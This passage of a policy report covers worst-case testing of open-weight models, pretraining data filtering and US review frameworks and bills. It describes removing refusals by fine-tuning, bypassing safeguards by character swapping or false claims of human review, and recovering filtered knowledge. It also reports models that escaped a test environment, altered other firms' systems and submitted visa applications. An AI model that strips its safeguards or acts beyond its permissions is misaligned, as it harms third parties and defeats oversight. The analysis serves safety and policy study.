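The July assessments describe models as published, but an attacker can retrain a model before using it. OpenAI had dealt with this problem a year earlier, when it prepared to release its gpt-oss models. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it accepts that a rigorous assessment of open weights should include "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could modify them.

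Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tested gpt-oss by simulating an attacker. OpenAI assumed a skilled group with good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, able to retrain gpt-oss but not to build such a model from scratch. It first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, which cut the refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing the model's general abilities. It then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and expert material, and separately in hacking, with 264 practice puzzles.

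On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the approximate human expert score of 20%. An evaluator who had tested only the published model would have recorded the refusals but missed the model's underlying knowledge.

The gains were smaller on other biology tests, and the model still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared it with o3, its own closed model, which it had rated below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded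 that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training.

The training improved hacking very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and without hints neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish any of five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues note that gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals had not been hiding any ability. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too early. They estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

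The difference between a model as published and its worst case depends on the subject. It is large where the model refuses to share what it knows. Where the model already does what people ask, as GLM-5.2 did on ExploitBench, removing refusals adds little, and ordinary capability tests come closer to the worst case. The Decoder suggests that K3's hacking scores lag behind its general ability because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking questions. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying a Claude model in this way. If The Decoder's explanation is right, K3's weakness comes from missing examples, and someone who had them might be able to train it away. Nobody has published a test of this.

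OpenAI's study is still the clearest public model of a worst-case test, but it has weaknesses as a basis for approval. OpenAI was judging its own product. The training sets were fairly small, the model had only simple tools, and nobody tried putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The researchers also worked on a near-final version of the model, not the released one. They did not give rival open models the same treatment, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Repeating the test would be expensive for a public body, which would need the weights, a great deal of computing, specialists in each subject, and training methods about as good as the developer's.

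### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If further training can remove a model's refusals, developers might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering, which means deleting documents on a subject before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect of filtering lasts. The team comes mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and from UK AISI.

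Researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full set of web and scientific text and others on filtered versions. The filter searched for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest version dropped every document with at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training, and the filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as those trained on the full set.

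The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the forbidden subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly disabled the main rival technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material it has already learned.

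O'Brien and colleagues also tested an obvious weakness of filtering. A filtered model could still use the answer to a question when they gave it a scientific abstract containing that answer, so a model that can search the web may not need to remember very much. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers measured knowledge largely through multiple-choice questions, which are a rough stand-in for the ability to make a weapon. On the original version of their main test, a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, and they had to remove the questions that were easiest to guess.

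Partial filtering of training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biological data sets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model that had seen all of that data, and found no difference in biology. Anthropic had moderate success in an experiment that filtered out data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline and left useful abilities intact.

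Newer work has made filtering look less durable, mainly by measuring the cost of an attack in dollars rather than training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* needs nearly ten hours on a single modern processor, which costs about $50. An attacker would still have to find the right text and know how to train a model.

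Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, experimented on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein, and developers usually release them with open weights. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models.

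The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even the largest model recovered its lost performance for between $47 and $79 of computing. OpenAI had imagined an attacker with more than 10,000 times that budget. The cost rose with size, from about $15 for a model of 650 million weights, so filtering might become an obstacle in much larger models. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all of the same design, and they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The missing data was also easy to get because most viral sequences are public.

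Filtering may not remove everything it targets. Scale, an AI company, worked with several universities and safety groups to study Evo 2, an open model of DNA whose developers left dangerous viruses out of its training data. Scale reports that harmful knowledge may persist inside the model and that common techniques can recover it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and the research company AE Studio, describes a method meant to make removing sensitive knowledge cheaper and more flexible. The method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only part of the time. The knowledge collects in the module, which the developer can delete before release. A company could publish the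 weights without the module and keep the complete model for approved laboratories.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained models of 800 million weights with four modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for private code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. Producing five differently restricted models took five training runs with filtering, but only one with modules. Modules also worked better when labels were incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the filtered model performed as well on the forbidden subjects as a normal model would after 85% of the normal training. The figure for the modular model was 60%, so it still had substantial capability in those subjects.

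Roland and colleagues found similar patterns in models of up to 5 billion weights. But their test of durability was mild: they fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They also don't know what happens when a developer then trains such a model as a chatbot, as nearly all do before release. And some subjects may be impossible to separate, because knowledge that helps people make vaccines overlaps with knowledge that helps them make weapons.

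These defences are hard to rank because researchers choose their own attacks and often use weak ones on their own defences. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that researchers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside teams break the best defences in several hundred. In response, it offers a common set of attacks. A reviewer should give little weight to a developer's own figure for tamper resistance until someone else has tried to break the safeguard, and should ask how much an attack costs in dollars as well as how many steps it takes.

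### What a pass certifies, and for how long

Suppose GLM-5.2 had passed a public body's tests, similar to CAISI's, before its release. The result would have applied to one file, in one compressed format, with its refusals in place. It would have meant that those particular evaluators had not got dangerous help from the model with the tools and computing power they allowed it. A worst-case study like OpenAI's supports a stronger conclusion, that a well-funded attacker who retrained the model would not have got such help either, but that conclusion still depends on the kind of attacker the evaluators assumed.

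Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the attacker they are testing against before they start, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Readers could then see that a result obtained against amateurs does not cover a state laboratory. They could also see where developers can no longer give an assurance. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

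How long a pass remains valid depends on what the evaluation tested. A pass that relies on trained-in refusals is no longer valid once somebody removes them. A pass also does not carry over to a fine-tuned version, which may have new abilities as well as fewer refusals.

A pass based on a comparison with other models lasts only until the comparison changes. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in hacking when it appeared on 16 June, and K3 overtook it a month later. Comparisons with closed models don't last much longer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AISI, estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models have since beaten that trend. A model that looks harmless next to the frontier in January may look even more harmless in June, although it can still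 do everything it could do before.

A pass lasts longest when it rests on the model's lack of ability, because the weights do not improve by themselves. But people still get more out of them by writing better agent software, giving the model more computing per task, or training it on examples that nobody had at the time of the test. It seems reasonable to trust such a result for some months, and longer if the evaluators left a wide margin between what the retrained model could do and what would be dangerous. The margin for K3 in hacking is not wide, because K3 has already completed a simulated attack on a whole network.

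Evidence that an open-weight model is dangerous stays valid longer than evidence that it is safe. If evaluators have seen a model break into a network, later work on it is unlikely to remove that ability from copies already in circulation, although the danger may shrink as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit. Evaluators can keep retesting the model after its release, but they can then use a bad result only to warn defenders and the companies that host it.

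## The voluntary US review and its treatment of open weights

The US government tests some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. In August 2026 the White House gave companies a formal framework for these tests. According to people who know its contents, the framework leaves out open-weight models made by US companies.

### From a reporting duty to testing agreements

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. Biden also ordered the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study open weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting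 open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights, consistent with NTIA's advice against restrictions.

After that, the government relied on voluntary testing by CAISI, which the Biden administration had founded as the AI Safety Institute. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, which they had recently renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. SecureWorld describes these five companies as all the major US frontier labs, but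 they do not include Meta or Nvidia, which both publish open weights.

Developers sometimes give CAISI a version of a model with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what it can do. CAISI also looks for ways around the safeguards. In its work with Anthropic, it found that users could bypass them by swapping characters or by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic fixed both problems. An open-weight publisher would learn more from the capability tests than from the safeguard tests, since users who have the weights can undo such fixes.

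CAISI's position is insecure. It has no permanent basis in law, and White House officials pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of ties to Anthropic. This may matter to a developer deciding whether to give CAISI unpublished weights.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In early May the administration was considering a mandatory review because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. After weeks of infighting, Trump signed a voluntary version. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up the review.

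The process begins with a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

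In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners. News reports often describe them as the last month before public release, but the public may have to wait longer. An open-weight publisher could follow the same sequence, much as Mistral did with Large 4, because it controls the weights until it posts them.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

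Ropes & Gray, a US law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The criteria are secret, and officials set them without the public consultation that usually precedes federal standards. A critique in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* says that the NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

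Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause covers publication and distribution as well as development, so it applies to posting weights. But it limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

### The August framework

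On 4 August, officials presented the framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption for open models to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The June order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, so the exemption came from the officials who wrote the framework.

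Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the government wants developers to submit a model as close to launch as possible, and that officials from several parts of the administration review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and even the developer's staff have limited use of it. Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps nothing from Meta or from SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

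Testing a nearly finished model makes it more likely that the result applies to the version people will use. But a developer who gets a bad result then has little time to retrain. An open-weight publisher cannot rely on filters instead, so it would have to delay the release.

The exemption may be temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials at the 4 August meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of the US reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says exempt models might be reviewed later if their abilities increased sharply. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

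The secrecy has critics in both parties. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Another policy researcher, Sam Hammond, filed a freedom of information request for the framework. Stan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition from left and right wanted the White House to publish it, and that few open-source developers had seen the preview. The White House had still not released it a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Open-weight developers know the least about these rules, though they would have to meet them if the exemption ended.

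### Arguments about the exemption

Most of the public arguments for leaving open weights out of the review come from industry. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter whose 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. He met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the following week. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights lower costs, spread access and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It concedes that modified versions of released weights are hard to trace or reverse. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

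This is an argument against bans, but not much of an argument against testing. The signatories even list rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". The campaign opposed a suggestion by some officials that the government restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for their developers' alleged copying of US ones. MacCarthy believes it also helped win US publishers an exemption from safety review.

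The exemption also spares smaller companies a regulatory burden. Nolan reports the view that this would help those trying to catch up with the leaders. Some open-weight developers fear instead that customers will prefer closed models because they look government-approved. Both effects are plausible, and it is too early to know which is larger.

Another possible reason for the exemption is that open models are not good enough at hacking to need a review. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that they do not yet match the best US models. But the capability threshold would already leave such models out, so the exemption makes a difference only when an open model passes the threshold, which is when a review would be most useful.

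Whether open models qualify therefore depends largely on what "state-of-the-art" means. If it means close to the best model available, open models that trail by some months may never qualify, however dangerous they become. If it means a fixed level of hacking ability, such as that of Mythos in April 2026, open models will probably reach it in time. The June order's "threshold" could mean either. A fixed level makes more sense for safety, because the release of a stronger model does not make a hospital's computers harder for a weaker one to break into.

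MacCarthy mainly argues that publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because a contractor had misconfigured the test environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the first model but not the second. The comparison is sound in principle, although Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta's closed models might also escape this framework.

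The federal benchmark measures hacking ability, which a model keeps even when it no longer refuses requests. This is a better reply to the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because people can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy instead replies that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too, but this is not very convincing because the developer of a closed model can control who fine-tunes it and revoke their access.

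### Weights published abroad

Even if the exemption ended, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would remain outside the framework because it applies only to US models. The review also depends on developers handing over their models before release, and the US government has few ways to persuade or pressure a company in Beijing to do so. Ropes & Gray adds that a foreign developer might face security objections at home if it submitted a model to an American intelligence agency.

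The other difficulty is timing, because a foreign developer can post its weights whenever it likes and US officials can't download them before everyone else can. CAISI had to test GLM-5.2 after its weights were public. It could test K3 earlier only because Moonshot first offered that model as an online service.

This is a large gap, because the strongest open-weight models of summer 2026 were Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for open weights. People who favour the exemption can reasonably ask why the government should slow American publishers when their users can switch to an unreviewed Chinese model the same day. The government would still learn from a review what the American models could do, but the review would not protect anyone from the Chinese ones.

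MacCarthy would close the gap by making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, whatever its origin. The government could not force Moonshot to comply, but it could bar Hugging Face and the American cloud companies from hosting a model that had failed. MacCarthy also thinks the United States gives up leverage in safety talks with China by exempting open models.

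The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Peng is right about anyone who can find another copy and has the hardware to run it, but many people rent their hardware from companies a US rule could reach. Khawam (2026) similarly concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

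A broad ban on Chinese models has little support in the industry. When journalists asked OpenAI's Greg Brockman about one in July, he said that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026), even though Chinese models compete with OpenAI's own.

### How voluntary the review is

OpenAI's experience in June 2026 suggests that a large company would find it hard to refuse. That month, after Trump had signed the order but before any framework existed, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick,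 wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI planned a limited rollout. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not want this arrangement long term and hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later. Officials had made a request, not an order, but OpenAI had seen that the government could go further. Anthropic had just withdrawn two models because of a Commerce Department export directive. In March the Pentagon had also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to weaken its safeguards on autonomous weapons, a decision a federal judge later called "Orwellian".

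Companies also face less direct pressure to take part. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards. Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme tends to become the standard of care, meaning the precautions expected of any responsible company, when most of an industry joins it. After an accident, a company that had skipped the review would have to explain why its competitors had taken part and it had not.

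MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because developers who do not cooperate face the threat of export controls. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, described it to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". Thierer's description is slightly too strong for the public evidence, since GPT-5.6 is a single case from before the framework existed and Altman expected a delay of weeks. For the largest closed developers, the review probably works like a requirement to submit models for testing, which the government may sometimes turn into a temporary requirement for approval.

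A request like the one to OpenAI would be harder on an open-weight publisher. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 to a few partners and widen access once officials were satisfied. An open-weight publisher could share its weights privately with a few partners, but the request would effectively ban open release for as long as it lasted. The exemption offers little protection, because officials did not need a framework to make the request to OpenAI.

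### The Super Intelligence Force

In September, after several incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, Trump turned to AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but said it was only "a start".

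On 4 October Trump announced a task force to continue the work, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. The name follows his order that federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

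The task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It partly restores the reporting that Trump ended in 2025, but it covers incidents instead of training runs and has no law behind it. Such a system would miss many incidents involving open weights, because the publisher usually cannot see what people do with their copies.

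On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Biosecurity goes beyond the June order, whose benchmark tests only hacking. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

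Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, listed the security of open weights among the priorities for the task force. Daws also mentions that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards.

In early December the six companies agreed to dates for their promises. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The promises are still voluntary. As Stan lists them, they include no exception for open-weight models, so they may cover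 Meta's and Nvidia's open releases even though the August framework did not.

The administration could extend that framework to open weights without announcing the change, since the text is secret. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

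## Proposals for mandatory approval, and the law on stopping publication

No federal statute requires developers to get government approval before they publish a model's weights, and the June executive order states that its own review creates no such requirement. Several members of Congress have proposed bills that would let the government block releases. These bills would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the US government to stop a publication in advance.

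### The three main bills

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November, and three representatives have since circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three bills is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of tests for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

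| | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan, a Democrat | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard | Federal safety standards |
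| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

MONITOR is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full system of government approval. They say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This overstates the similarity, because the administration's review is voluntary and excludes US open-weight models. But MONITOR would turn requests like the one made to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 into a legal condition of release.

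SAFE may not be much milder in practice. A developer that must meet the government's standards and knows the Commerce Secretary can block the release will probably wait for a clear sign that the release will be allowed. The sponsors described their outline in softer terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs speaks of "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and Maloy of "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

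FRONTIER has become stricter since the summer. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that its June predecessor relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over releases. The bill has also lost its formal Republican backing, as Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July version, has not signed on to the new one, though Trahan is still talking to him. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

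SAFE's evaluators would work inside the company, so an open-weight developer would not have to send its unpublished weights anywhere. OpenAI proposed a weaker scheme, in which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this plan that the testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. The institute also notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

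Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Britain's AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If a closed model were released on the day the bill passed, an open-weight model could therefore match its hacking ability long before the testing duty began.

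The sponsors also have little time left, because any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats take control of the new Congress, so the sponsors may find it easier to get a hearing when they reintroduce their bills.

### Which models and whose versions

An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have created a federal testing programme mainly to give Congress evidence for later rules. The newer bills would act on test results, so their definitions of a covered model have more serious consequences.

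Schiff's release describes MONITOR's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July version of FRONTIER defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order. Operations used in later substantial modifications counted towards the total. If a developer trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then substantially modified it with another 6 × 10^24, the total of 1.01 × 10^26 would have exceeded the threshold.

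A threshold like this would exempt most open-weight publishers. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text. The first Apertus had 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion fragments, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. FRONTIER's July version also had higher tiers for developers that, with their affiliates, had spent more than set amounts on AI over the previous 36 months.

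It is less clear what happens when someone fine-tunes a model already over the threshold. The July version defined a frontier developer as anyone who had trained such a model or started to. If the compute counted for a fine-tuned version includes the original training, a student who fine-tunes one for an afternoon on a rented processor could become a frontier developer. If it doesn't, the original publisher may be responsible for changes it never saw.

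Other drafts are clearer about who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote a model statute under which anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not have taken over the developer's duties. Ball's rule is fairer to the original publisher, but it would put duties on many people who could not afford testing. SB 1047 would have spared those people but left the original publisher responsible for their versions.

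A more basic problem with emergency powers is that a developer cannot shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Under such an order, Moonshot could shut down only its own Kimi K3 service. SB 1047 addressed this problem by limiting its shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. Developers could then comply, but the duty was nearly useless against an open-weight model.

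### Whether the SAFE draft would end open releases

Critics of the SAFE draft say its rules on publication and liability would end open-weight releases. Whether the publication rules would do so depends on the standards the government set. If a model needed safeguards that still worked after release, no capable open-weight model could pass today, because attackers can cheaply fine-tune refusals away. If the standard were instead based on what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, a developer could pass by showing that even the retrained model was not dangerous, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss in 2025. The second standard would block some open models but allow most.

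SAFE would also let CAISI require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". An open-weight developer can do both in its own laboratory but can't supervise what others do with their copies, so a rule requiring human oversight of every deployment would effectively ban open-weight releases.

The critics have a better case on liability. Under SAFE, a developer would be liable for unintended actions that its model takes against third parties. Suppose a company runs an open-weight model as an agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to. The developer's copyright licence disclaims all liability, but the hospital never accepted that licence, so the disclaimer would not bind it. The developer did not choose the agent's tools, could not see its logs or switch it off, and may not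 have earned anything from the copy. A closed developer would face the same liability, but it can monitor its model's use and charge customers enough to cover the risk.

The word "unintended" narrows the rule a good deal. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital intends the attack, so on an ordinary reading the rule would not cover the misuse that people fear most from open weights. It would mainly cover agents that go wrong by themselves.

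Even so, a large American company with a near-frontier model would have good reason to keep the weights and sell access. Small models would hardly be affected if the bill covers only frontier ones, and a court judgment would be hard to collect from a publisher in Beijing. SAFE would therefore not end all open-weight releases, but it could well end American releases of the most capable models. Congress could reduce that effect by ending the publisher's liability once someone else has substantially modified the model, or by limiting liability to publishers who skipped or failed the required tests.

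### What state laws already require

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, which are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws do not require approval before a model is released.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It does not exempt open weights. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes posting the weights. The developer must publish a report on the model by the time it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments in the report. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about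 a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both state laws use revenue only to identify "large" developers, so a small company that trains a big enough model still has the basic duties.

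An open-weight publisher can meet most of these duties by testing its own model and writing up the results, but it can report only the incidents it learns about.

California may go further. In November 2026 it proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. Federal law could still override the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have done so, and would also have created a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

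### Prior restraint

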